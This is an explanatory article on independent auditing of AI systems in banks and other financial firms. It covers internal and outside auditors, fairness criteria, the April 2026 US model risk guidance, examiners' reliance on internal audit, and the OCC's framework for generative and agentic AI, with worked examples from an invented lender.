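# Independent audits of AI systems in financial firms: internal audit, outside auditors and evidence for regulators

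## What an audit of an AI system is and who carries it out

Banks, other lenders and insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) to approve or refuse credit, price risk, detect fraud and answer customers. An audit of such a system is an independent, evidence-based check of whether the system and the people who run it meet requirements set in advance. Some audits are done by internal audit, the firm's own assurance function, which is separate from the business and reports to the audit committee of the board of directors. Others are done by outside auditors, meaning reviewers from any other organisation, such as accounting firms, certifiers, specialists in bias testing and monitors appointed under a settlement. Regulators' own staff, called examiners, inspect firms, can request their documents and decide how far to rely on the auditors' work.

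Most of the arrangements for auditing financial firms are older than AI. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which writes the profession's standards, dates from 1941, and bank supervisors developed their expectations of auditors around loan files and accounts. A credit model that learns from data can be audited under the same arrangements, but this is sometimes difficult because the model can change several times between yearly audits, and the people best able to test it often work for the team that built it.

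### One credit decision and the three lines

In an invented case, a self-employed woman applies online for a $15,000 loan. A machine-learning model trained on past borrowers' repayment records estimates her chance of default at 9 per cent. The bank's cut-off is 8 per cent, so the software refuses her within seconds and the bank sends her a letter giving the main reasons.

The consumer lending business chose the model, set the cut-off and earns the profit on the loans, so it owns the risk. Risk and compliance staff challenge the business by asking whether the model predicts well enough and whether the refusals are lawful. Internal audit checks both groups. Banks call this division the three lines. The first line is wherever the business creates risk, according to *Internal and External Audits* (2016), a handbook for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates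 US national banks. The IIA's *Three Lines Model* (2020) points out that all three lines work at the same time, not in sequence.

Risk and compliance staff may report directly to the board, and the law often requires this at regulated financial firms. The IIA still regards them as part of management and "never fully independent" of it, because their advice and challenge feed into management's decisions. Only internal audit is fully independent. The IIA issued a new version of the Three Lines Model in July 2026, which its *Statements of Position* page describes as written mainly for boards. The core structure stayed the same, according to Mims (2026) in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, a summary from the accounting firm CRI.

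### Monitoring, validation, internal audit and examination

People use "audit" loosely for several kinds of checking. To see how they differ, suppose that in April, before the woman applied, a data supplier began sending monthly instead of yearly income for self-employed people, and nobody at the bank noticed. The yearly income the model uses for her is now a twelfth of the real figure.

Monitoring means routinely checking a system while it is in use. The lending team tracks approval rates and defaults every week, and its charts show approvals of self-employed applicants falling from April. Staff who run a system are well placed to spot such a drop, but they also have the most reason to explain it away. Similarly, the OCC says that directors who rely too heavily on business managers' assessments of their own controls may not learn of a weakness until it has become expensive.

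Validation is technical testing of whether a model is sound and fit for its use, normally done by people who did not build it. A validator might run the model on loans it has never seen, compare predicted with actual defaults, and trace each input to its source, which would expose the income error. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls the underlying idea "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, independent experts with enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed.

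Internal auditors instead ask whether the bank's system for controlling its models worked. The auditor finds that bank policy requires a new validation whenever a data source changes, that the supplier announced the change in March, and that nobody told the validators. The defect in the model has revealed a defect in the bank's procedures, which could let the next error through too. The consultancy iason explains that, under the 2026 US guidance, internal audit should evaluate how well model risk management works and should not repeat the validation.

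That boundary is less clear in practice. The Basel Committee's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026), guidelines from the international body of bank supervisors, includes in internal audit's scope the approval and maintenance of risk models and the checks on whether a model's data sources are consistent, timely and reliable. Auditors need to be able to tell a weak validation from a strong one, because otherwise they can confirm only that a validation report exists.

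Examiners work for the regulator and have no duty to provide assurance to the bank's board. OCC examiners assess a bank's whole audit function in every supervisory cycle, and their conclusions can change how much else they inspect. In the invented case, an examiner might ask why internal audit had not looked at the data feeds for three years, and then widen the inspection.

### Criteria: what auditors compare the evidence with

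Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with standards, regulations or ethical guidelines fixed in advance. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) use more precise terms, defining criteria as specifications of the desired state of whatever the auditor reviews, and a finding as a gap between the criteria and the actual condition. An auditor without criteria can still give a very useful description of a system, but has no basis for a finding.

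For the loan model the criteria could come from several places:

- **Law.** Lenders must not discriminate unlawfully, and US lenders must give an applicant the specific reasons for a refusal.
- **Firm policy.** The bank's own rules may demand a new validation after every change of data source, or a second look by a human at borderline refusals.
- **A standard.** Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish requirements that a firm can adopt and ask a certifier to check.
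- **A contract.** The company that supplied the model may have promised to announce changes, or an investor who buys the loans may have insisted on certain lending rules.

The choice of fairness definition matters because the same system can meet one definition and fail another. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, use the best-known example, COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica argued that it discriminated against Black defendants because, among people who did not reoffend, it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often. The developer applied a different definition of fairness to the same data and replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score stood for the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

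A lender can face the same dispute. Suppose that a model labels applicants high risk or low risk. In both group A and group B, half of the high-risk applicants and a tenth of the low-risk ones would default. The model labels 200 of 1,000 applicants high risk in group A, and 500 of 1,000 in group B. Group A then contains 820 people who would repay, and the model labels 100 of them high risk, or 12 per cent. Group B contains 700 people who would repay, and the model labels 250 of them high risk, or 36 per cent. An auditor who tests for calibration, meaning that each label implies the same default rate in both groups, would pass this model. An auditor who tests for equal treatment of people who would repay would fail it, and neither would be mistaken. If a report concludes that a model is "fair", readers therefore need to know which criterion the auditor used.

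### Design, operation and degrees of assurance

Most audit work concerns controls, the measures by which a firm keeps a risk within bounds. A control can fail in its design or in its operation. Suppose the bank has a loan officer review every refusal close to the cut-off. If the officer sees only the model's score, the control is badly designed, because the officer can't detect a wrong income figure from the score. If the officer sees the full application but clears 400 cases an hour, the control is well designed but fails in operation. An auditor can judge the design by reading the procedure and following one case through it. To judge operating effectiveness, meaning whether the control worked in practice over a period, the auditor needs evidence from across that period, usually a sample of cases.

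The difference matters when a bank buys its model from a supplier. Suppliers often commission a Service Organization Control (SOC) report on their own controls and give it to clients. A type 1 report does not test operating effectiveness, so, the OCC notes, banks subject to the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the US law on corporate financial reporting, usually do not accept it. The OCC also expects internal audit to confirm a manager's report that a problem is solved before closing the issue and, for serious problems, to test the repaired control over a suitable period.

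In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) cite the 2017 data breach at the credit bureau Equifax as a warning of what can happen when reviewers check only the paperwork. Equifax had risk registers and written incident policies, but staff had not patched known software vulnerabilities, and intruders got in through them.

Audits also differ in the level of assurance they provide. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence, though never certainty, and it allows the auditor to state a positive conclusion, such as that the controls over the loan model operated effectively from January to June. Limited assurance rests on less work and supports a weaker statement, commonly that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest otherwise. Under the IIA standards, the level depends on the nature, timing and extent of the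 auditor's procedures. One reason to choose limited assurance is speed. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that provide it on an emerging risk within six to eight weeks, when a full audit would come too late to be useful.

For AI systems, audit conclusions at both levels go out of date quickly. A conclusion about January to June covers only the model versions that ran and the people who applied in those months. Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating auditing as a statistical problem, in which the auditor keeps estimating the risk that a deployed system violates a stated constraint as data and users change. This suits measurable properties such as error rates, but it is less clear how it would assess whether a committee took its approval decision seriously.

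### How internal audit stays independent

Firms pay their own internal auditors, so the profession's rules are meant to separate these auditors from the managers whose work they judge. The rules distinguish independence, which is a property of the audit function, from objectivity, which is an unbiased attitude in the individual auditor.

Internal audit's independence depends first on whom its head reports to. Under the IIA standards, the head of internal audit, or chief audit executive, answers directly to the board. The board authorises the executive's appointment and removal, approves the audit plan and budget, and meets the executive without senior managers present. The chief audit executive usually also reports to a manager, preferably the chief executive, for day-to-day administration. The chief audit executive must confirm to the board at least once a year that the function is still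 independent and disclose any incident that may have compromised its independence.

The board approves a charter that sets out internal audit's authority. The Basel Committee wants a bank's charter to give internal auditors "full and unconditional access" to records, files and data, including the minutes of decision-making bodies. It also says their scope should cover every activity, including outsourced ones. For the loan model, that should mean access to the code, the training data and the minutes of the meeting that set the cut-off. If the model came from a supplier, the bank's auditors can see only what the bank has a right to see, so their access depends as much on the purchase contract as on the charter.

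The rule against auditing one's own work is especially hard to apply to AI, because the only auditor who understands a model may be someone who recently worked on it. Under the IIA standards, an auditor who had responsibility for an activity within the previous 12 months is presumed not to be objective about it. A data scientist who moves from the lending team to internal audit in March therefore cannot give assurance on the team's model until the following March. The Basel Committee asks for a "sufficiently long" cooling-off period but does not specify its length. Moves from audit into the business can also cast doubt on an audit, and the OCC reports that most banks review or repeat an audit if the auditor later takes a job in the audited area.

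Chief audit executives can lose their independence by taking on management work. A bank with too few people who understand AI, for example, may ask its chief audit executive to run the new AI risk committee. The IIA standards then require someone else to provide assurance on that committee's work, such as an outside provider who reports independently to the board. If the appointment was temporary, this arrangement must continue for 12 months after the appointment ends. Internal auditors can still give limited advice. The OCC lets them comment on a draft AI policy, for instance, but they should not approve, design or implement it.

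The Basel Committee wants the pay of audit staff set independently of the business lines they audit. The IIA also warns against bonuses that depend on how many findings an auditor produces.

### In-house, co-sourced and outsourced staff

A firm can staff its internal audit function with its own employees, keep a core team and bring in specialists for particular audits (co-sourcing), or contract out the whole function. The OCC treats outsourced internal audit as internal rather than external audit, even when a large accounting firm does the work. It wants the contract to guarantee examiners full and timely access to the reports and working papers (the auditor's record of the tests). US independence rules bar the accounting firm that audits a listed bank's financial statements from doing the bank's internal audits.

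Gomez and colleagues compare the three arrangements for companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Employees know the systems, follow repairs over time and can handle sensitive material without sending it outside, but outsiders may suspect them of "marking one's own homework". A contractor can start quickly with mature methods and looks more independent, but knows less about how the firm works in practice and may hope to sell it consulting too. They favour a chief audit executive on the staff who calls in specialists as needed. Their worry about the theft of powerful models applies only weakly to a consumer lender, whose main secrets are customer data and lending rules. Outsourcing therefore probably adds less security risk for a bank than for an AI developer.

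The choice need not be permanent. Monzo, a British app-based bank, had fully outsourced internal audit in 2018, then moved to co-sourcing and, by 2024, to a largely in-house team. When outside experts take part, the Basel Committee holds the head of internal audit responsible for overseeing them and making sure the bank's own auditors learn from them.

### The kinds of outside auditor

Outside auditors differ in who hires them, what they examine and who reads the result:

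- A **financial statement auditor**, whom the board or its audit committee hires, examines the accounts and often the controls behind them, for investors and regulators.
- A **service organisation auditor**, whom a supplier hires, examines the supplier's controls and writes a report for its business clients.
- A **certifier**, whom the firm or its supplier hires, checks a management system or product against a published standard and issues a certificate that customers can see.
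- A **bias auditor**, whom the firm usually hires, compares the system's results across groups of people and reports to the firm, which may publish a summary.
- A **monitor** takes office under a settlement or agreement, usually at the firm's expense, and reports on the firm's conduct to the other party and sometimes to the public.
- An **expert appointed at a regulator's order**, whom the firm generally pays, examines the questions that the regulator has set and reports to the regulator as well as the firm.
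- **Researchers and journalists**, whom the firm does not hire at all, probe a system from outside and publish what they find.

Auditors see very different amounts of the system, and Vadlamani and colleagues sort them by the access they typically have. Internal teams have white-box access, meaning they can examine the model's inner workings and training process. Trusted third parties usually get grey-box access, which covers documents and controlled tests, and regulators get that or more. Independent researchers have black-box access, which lets them submit inputs and observe outputs.

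The main argument for internal audit is access, along with continuity, since the auditor who found the income error one year can return the next to check whether the repair held. However, internal auditors work for the firm they audit, and Verma and colleagues report that firms rarely share the results with outsiders, who find internal audits less credible partly for that reason. A refused applicant cannot find out whether internal audit ever examined the model that refused her.

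Outsiders are further removed from the managers and can sometimes publish their findings, but many depend on the client's fee, and those who don't often get little access. Even an invited reviewer may have to trust much of what the company says. When the AI developer Anthropic asked METR, an independent evaluator, to review its analysis of sabotage risk, METR relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence, according to Gomez and colleagues. Verma and colleagues warn that if outsiders arrive only after a system is in use, harm can spread before anyone corrects the fault. In lending, that means more applicants like the woman with the wrong income figure.

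## US banks: internal audit under the 2026 model risk guidance

From 2011 until April 2026, internal auditors at US banks had a detailed list of what regulators expected them to check about models. The Federal Reserve and the OCC published the list in guidance known as SR 11-7, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the supervisor of many state-chartered banks, adopted in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with a shorter text, SR 26-2 (OCC Bulletin 2026-13), which has two sentences on internal audit. Around the same time, the Federal Reserve told its examiners to rely more on internal auditors' work. Auditors' conclusions therefore matter more than before, although auditors have less official instruction about models.

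### The 2011 task list

Under the 2011 guidance, internal auditors had to judge the bank's whole system for managing models without repeating the work of the people who ran it. They looked for models that produced wrong numbers and for sound models that staff used for unsuitable purposes. They needed enough modelling expertise to do this and reported their findings to the board.

Several of the tasks would have led an auditor to the fault in the invented loan model, which since April had received monthly incomes and treated them as yearly ones. The Federal Reserve's 2026 text covers most of the same subjects but drops the specific audit tasks:

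| Internal audit's task in 2011 | Question for the loan model | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Assess whether the model inventory is accurate and complete | Does the inventory list the model and its income feed? | An inventory is common industry practice; no audit task |
| Check records to see whether validations happen on time | Did anyone validate the model again after the supplier changed its data? | Timing varies with the model and its use; no audit task |
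| Judge the validators' objectivity, competence and standing | Could the validators have stopped the lending team from using the model? | Validators and other challengers need expertise, sufficient independence and influence; no audit task |
| Test whether staff follow the procedures for updating models | Who should have told the validators about the change? | Auditors generally evaluate whether staff carry out policies |
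| Evaluate the reliability of the data that models use | Do the incomes match the applicants' documents? | Developers may assess data quality when they test a model; no audit task |

Auditors also had to review the work of outside validators as rigorously as work done in-house. Any auditor who had carried out validations could not take part in assessing the overall system.

The list was never law, but examiners long treated it as if it were, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, mentions industry feedback that the guidance had become more prescriptive in practice than the agencies intended, especially for community banks. The OCC had already responded to part of that complaint in 2025, when it told community banks they did not have to validate their models every year.

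### What the agencies changed in April 2026

The earlier guidance defined a model as any quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates. Under the 2026 guidance, the method must be "complex", and mathematical theory alone no longer counts. The agencies also exclude simple arithmetic and rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Conventional machine learning stays in scope, and so does the loan model. But its 8 per cent cut-off is a plain rule, so a bank might leave it off the inventory. An auditor who worked only from the inventory would then examine the model's score but not the rule that decides who gets a loan.

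The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The FDIC's version of the old guidance had a $1 billion threshold, while the Federal Reserve applied its version to every bank it supervised, according to size and complexity. The new guidance may still be relevant to smaller banks whose models are unusually widespread or complex. A $20 billion online lender that uses machine learning to score every applicant would probably be one of them.

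The agencies also changed the definition of model risk, which may matter more for lending than the size threshold does. The 2011 definition covered the potential for adverse consequences, including damage to the bank's reputation, but the 2026 definition covers only the potential for adverse financial consequences. Banks rate a model's materiality by its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business depends on it. If they judge a model immaterial, they may do little more than list it and watch its performance.

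Suppose the income error leads a bank with $60 billion in assets to refuse $15,000 loans to 5,000 people who would have repaid. The bank forgoes $75 million of lending and, at a profit margin of 4 per cent, about $3 million a year in profit, which is minor for a bank of this size. A materiality rating based only on the bank's losses, and not on the harm to those borrowers, could therefore class a consumer lending model as low risk. Since the rating determines how much checking the model gets, internal auditors have good reason to test the rating itself.

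The agencies relaxed their position on organisational independence in 2026. The 2011 guidance dealt at length with separating validators from developers, and with validators' pay and authority. Under the 2026 guidance, the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". People who challenge a model still need enough independence to stay objective, but a bank could now more easily defend having developers and validators report to the same manager. This makes the auditor's job harder, because judging rigour takes more than checking reporting lines on an organisation chart. The auditor has to go through the validators' work to see which assumptions they questioned and whether their objections ever changed a model.

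A bank with an urgent business need may also use a model before validation is complete, if it sets suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The guidance has no time limit for this, so an auditor could ask how many models are running without completed validation and for how long.

Finally, the agencies said that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism. The FDIC's notice, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), is slightly narrower, stating that non-compliance "alone" will not result in criticism. A footnote in the guidance supports the narrower reading, because it states that the agencies can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor model risk management.

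This creates a problem for internal auditors, who need criteria to audit against. Orrick suggests that banks review policies they built around the old guidance, including fixed validation cycles and lists of audit tasks. If the bank in the example deletes its rule that a new data source requires a new validation, its auditor can no longer report the missed validation as a breach of policy. The auditor can still argue that the policy is too weak, but managers can more easily dismiss that as a difference of opinion.

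On the same day, the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, another possible source of criteria for lenders, in its bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The 1997 guidance included an appendix on safety, soundness and compliance.

### Generative and agentic AI

The guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which takes actions through software tools. The agencies left both out because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies expect each bank to use its general risk management and governance practices to determine suitable controls for them.

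The exclusion is awkward for systems that combine several kinds of AI. A bank might use a language model to read applicants' bank statements and pass an income figure to a conventional credit model. The guidance covers only the credit model, although a misread bank statement does the same damage as the supplier's faulty data. An auditor who follows an application from upload to decision has to examine both models. The bank can apply the same validation standards to both, and writing this into policy would give its auditors a clearer basis for findings.

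Consumer law applies whichever technology a lender uses, so the rules on refusals and discrimination also cover decisions made with a language model. Banks must also avoid unsafe or unsound practices, though the OCC and the FDIC narrowed that term in an August 2026 rule. The rule took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). According to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a practice is unsafe or unsound only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have already materially harmed the bank's financial condition or, if continued, be likely to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the fund that insures deposits.

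The same rule limits matters requiring attention (MRAs), the formal findings that examiners use to make a bank correct a problem. Examiners can issue an MRA only for an actual violation of banking or banking-related law, or for an imprudent practice that has caused, or can reasonably be expected to cause, material financial harm. For lesser weaknesses they can make a "supervisory observation", which need not go to the bank's board and leaves the bank to decide whether to act. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

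Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr criticised the draft rule in a speech, *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* (2025). He pointed out that a bank with "woefully deficient" controls against discrimination might escape an MRA unless it had broken the law or examiners could point to material financial harm. The final rule still has that gap. If a bank lets a poorly tested chatbot advise loan applicants, examiners may be able to offer only an observation until one of the chatbot's answers breaks the law. Internal auditors, however, can report a weak control before it has harmed anyone.

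The largest national banks have further obligations under the OCC's heightened standards, which are guidelines on how they should govern risk. Unlike the model guidance, these standards rest on a statute that authorises the OCC to prescribe safety and soundness standards. In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed to raise the threshold for the heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion in average assets. That would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to eight, according to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026). The $60 billion lender in the example would no longer have to meet the standards.

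Banks that buy their AI have less to examine. For conventional models, the agencies regard validating a supplier's product as an important part of model risk management, even if the supplier withholds its code and data. Banks can still compare the model's predictions with what their own customers later did. The agencies give no equivalent advice for generative models, so a bank has to rely on its general supplier controls and the access it negotiated in the contract.

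In April the agencies said they would soon ask for public comment on how banks use AI, including generative AI and AI agents. A call for comments imposes no duties, so by itself it would not give auditors new criteria. The OCC issued its own framework in November 2026.

### Specialist teams and direct tests

A bank with many models can employ specialist model auditors, who understand statistics and validation, alongside technology auditors, who check the systems that store data, move it and release new software. Both teams could miss the income error in the hypothetical example. Technology auditors may see that the supplier's files arrive complete and on time, and model auditors may see that the last validation found no fault, but neither team would notice that the meaning of a figure had changed unless someone followed it from the supplier into the model. This is a good reason to plan one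 audit of the whole lending process, with people from both teams.

Banks that lack these skills can bring in outside specialists. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that did so had to agree a written scope and name an employee who could understand and evaluate the results. It also needed a plan in case the outside firm became unavailable or did poor work. The 2026 text is less specific and states a general principle of proper oversight and clear responsibilities. Even so, a bank has good reason to keep the old conditions, because an audit team that can't evaluate a specialist's tests has to take the conclusion on trust.

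Auditors also have to decide how much testing to do themselves. Under both versions of the guidance, they are not supposed to duplicate validation, so much of their work is auditing the validation function. They read its reports, check that it had the right data and see whether managers dealt with its objections. This takes less time than testing models directly, but the auditors may miss whatever the validators missed. If the validators last reviewed the loan model in February, even an excellent report could omit an error that began in April.

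A small direct test can fill that gap. The auditor might pick 25 applications at random from those received since April and compare the income the model used with the applicant's documents. If one applicant in ten is self-employed, the sample has about a 93 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^25) of including at least one and so exposing the error. Deliberately including some self-employed applicants would raise that chance. The test checks whether the data controls work, so it does not repeat the validation, which measures how well the model predicts.

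Auditors with the skills for such tests have often worked as validators. The 2026 guidance omits the old rule that barred anyone who performed validations from the overall assessment, but the IIA's 12-month rule against auditing one's own work has a similar effect. A bank with only two or three people who understand machine learning may therefore need outside help.

### Examiners' reliance on internal auditors

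After examiners issue a finding, the bank must fix the problem and someone must confirm that the fix works. Internal auditors have long done the first check. An older article in the trade magazine ACAMS Today describes them testing the design and operating effectiveness of a fix before the bank presents it to regulators. Examiners then often validated the fix themselves.

In October 2025, the Federal Reserve told its examiners to stop most of this repeat work. *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025) told them to rely on internal audit's validation wherever the function had a satisfactory rating. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) revised this in April, so examiners must now assess internal audit's validation and rely on it if it is satisfactory. They validate the repair themselves only if they have found internal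 audit ineffective or unsatisfactory, if the bank has no internal audit function, or if its auditors have not validated the repair.

Examiners should also no longer keep a finding open to see whether a repair lasts. They should close it promptly and issue a new one if the problem returns. Under the OCC's revised manual, examiners should similarly close an MRA once the bank has corrected the problem and validated that the correction works, without waiting for sustained performance, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026).

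Suppose examiners had ordered the bank in the example to check incoming data before they reach any model, because errors could cause material losses across its loan book. In June, internal audit confirms that the new check exists and catches a planted error, and the examiners close the finding. By December, the bank has changed suppliers twice. If the check has stopped working, the examiners may not find out until they next review the area or losses appear. Internal audit is responsible for retesting the check to see whether it has kept working.

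Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the wider change of approach in *Opening Remarks* (2026). She argued that too many MRAs concerned committee attendance, gaps in policy documents or trivial breaches of limits, which rarely predict that a bank will fail, and that examiners should spend more time on problems that could cause a failure. The Federal Reserve also began reviewing all its outstanding safety and soundness MRAs and planned to downgrade those that did not meet its standards to non-binding observations.

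This argument is stronger for a missing signature than for missing records behind a credit model. An auditor who wants to know why a bank refused someone credit eight months ago needs the model version, the input data and the approval record from that time. If the bank did not keep them, no one can test the decision. Few such gaps would threaten a large bank's solvency, so examiners may now leave most of them to internal audit.

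*The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up* (2026), a report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, gives some support to the complaint that examiners took too long. The inspector general's office examined 15 findings at 13 large banks. Six came from reviews that compared several banks, and examiners took several months to close five of these after the banks had submitted their evidence. The sample is small. The delays arose mainly because staff waited for the next annual review before finishing the old one, and the Federal Reserve could perhaps have shortened them without giving up its own validation.

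Barr's main objection is that the new approach in effect lets banks decide whether a supervisory finding should be lifted, with internal auditors replacing examiners. Barr notes that the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed mortgage companies, sometimes accepted validation by the companies' internal auditors without checking it independently. In 2018 the regulator's inspector general warned that relying on internal auditors "without a predicate supervisory conclusion" could impair the regulator's assessments. Barr adds that the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision staff by 30 per cent by the end of 2026, which would leave fewer people to notice mistakes.

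Barr was speaking about the October version. The April revision answers part of his objection, because examiners must now assess the auditors' validation as well as their rating. Examiners still generally do no testing of their own, so they depend on the evidence that the auditors chose to collect. The rating may also be old. A Federal Reserve official told the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG) that examiners review the effectiveness of a bank's internal audit roughly once every three years. A bank could earn a satisfactory rating for auditing ordinary loans, then introduce machine learning and lose its only model auditor before the next review. The OIG suggested more frequent assessments now that so much depends on them.

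Greater reliance may also put auditors under more pressure from their colleagues. *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reports this concern among regulators and risk managers. If an auditor's approval is enough to close a finding, managers have more reason to argue with an auditor who withholds it.

Another part of the April principles, however, gives managers a reason to want capable auditors. If a bank finds a serious deficiency itself and promptly starts a reasonable repair, examiners will normally treat the deficiency as an observation and not issue an MRA. Managers therefore benefit when internal audit finds a fault before the examiners do, provided they act on it. This is less help to an auditor who has to tell managers that a promised repair has failed.

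Barr said that the Federal Reserve would not apply the new arrangement to consumer compliance, which is an important exception for lenders. If examiners found that the loan model's data controls threatened the bank's finances, they could accept internal audit's confirmation that the bank had fixed them, but they would still have to check the fix themselves if they found that the model discriminated unlawfully against applicants.

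## What US bank examiners ask to see

In April 2026 the US banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their model risk guidance. But by June regulators were asking banks about AI, both in writing and in conversation, according to unnamed sources cited by The Daily Record (2026). The sources said regulators wanted to understand how banks used the technology and were not yet telling them what to do. The Federal Reserve declined to comment, and the OCC did not respond.

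Multimodal's industry newsletter *FDIC approved a bank built for AI agents* says examiners ask about AI governance, the risks of relying on suppliers, and whether the bank can shut a system down in an emergency. It also claims that these questions now come up in every routine examination, which goes further than the June report supports. Examiners could ask them without new rules. Cain notes in *Preparing for AI Governance Examinations* that the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which US regulators coordinate their methods, had not issued an AI handbook. Banks should therefore expect examiners to apply their existing standards to AI.

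Banks got a much better idea of examiners' likely questions after state regulators published an examiner guide in September and the OCC published one in November.

### The OCC's six pillars

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54, 2026) introduced a framework for examining how banks use AI in ordinary business, including credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. Following an executive order, the OCC now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence" (SI), but the term does not imply abilities above human level. The OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance still applies to conventional models. The OCC prepared the document with the help of AI, and a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

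The framework has sixteen components, grouped into six pillars. To see what they involve, suppose that the invented lender adds an AI agent to its loan process. The agent reads applicants' bank statements, emails them about missing pages and closes any application that is still incomplete after ten days. It makes no credit decisions, although an applicant whose file it closes doesn't get a loan either. The last column of the table applies each pillar to this agent:

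| Pillar | Components | Question an examiner might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Can the agent close an application, or only recommend closing it? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What happens to applicants if the agent misses a page they sent? |
| Control | Human control; management of model risk; governance of data; privacy; compliance with the law; cybersecurity | Does anyone check a closure before it takes effect? |
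| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human control; monitoring of performance; reporting and transparency | Which executive is accountable for the agent? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Who can switch the agent off, and who reads the statements then? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | What evidence is there that the check on closures worked last quarter? |

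Two of the components appear under two pillars each. One of them, human control, takes two forms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A human in the loop reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, while a human on the loop watches the system work and has the authority and practical ability to step in. If an agent closes 500 files overnight while the only person on duty is handling something else, the bank has neither, even if its policy names a supervisor.

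Under the purpose pillar, according to Morrison Foerster, a bank may write down what a system is for, what it is not for, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, and when a human must review or suspend it. The bank may do this before deployment and again after a material change. An auditor can then compare the written permissions with those in the software. If the policy lets the agent read statements but its account can also edit income figures, the auditor can find that gap without understanding how the language model works.

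### Risk tiers based on consequences

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers. A bank may classify a use by the potential consequences of a failure, how much agency it gives the system and how closely humans oversee it. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

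Morrison Foerster lists further factors, including whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are, how explainable the output is and how customers are affected. The effect on customers is important for lenders because only financial consequences count under the April guidance, while harm to applicants can raise the tier under the November framework. The invented lender could therefore give a low rating to the credit model that scores applicants and a high rating to the agent that collects their documents. Both ratings would follow official texts, but an internal auditor reviewing the whole lending process would have good reason to ask managers to reconcile them.

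Higher tiers may call for tighter limits on what a system can do alone, more direct human oversight, more independent validation and stronger plans for handling failures. The OCC tells examiners to look at what AI adds to existing categories of risk, such as credit, operational and compliance risk, rather than treat it as a separate category. A bank does not have to define a separate risk appetite for AI (how much of that risk it will accept), though Morrison Foerster's summary of the governance component mentions that a board may set one.

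### Assurance

Most of what auditors produce falls under the assurance pillar, which concerns evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively". This is close to what auditors call operating effectiveness, so the bank needs records from when the system was running.

According to Morrison Foerster, how much testing is appropriate, how often it is done and who does it may depend on how material the use is. For generative AI, a bank also has to decide how many cases to test. If the agent wrongly closes one application in 100, a tester who tries 100 randomly chosen files has a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of seeing no error and concluding that the agent works. With 300 files, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Language models can also give different outputs for the same input, so the agent may read a statement correctly one time and wrongly the next. A careful tester would therefore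 run some files several times and record every result.

Average accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. Morrison Foerster's account of the monitoring component covers both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. The agent might be right 99 per cent of the time and still fail on most statements from one small credit union whose layout it can't read. A random sample would seldom include those applicants, so the tester also needs to choose some unusual files.

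Documentation and auditability let someone who was not involved find out later what happened. For the agent, an examiner might pick one closed application and ask which pages the applicant sent, what the agent extracted from them, which model version was running and whether a human looked at the closure. Data governance may extend to data that AI systems create, such as prompts, outputs and logs. A bank that deletes the agent's logs after 30 days could not answer the examiner's questions about a closure from last quarter, even if the agent performed well.

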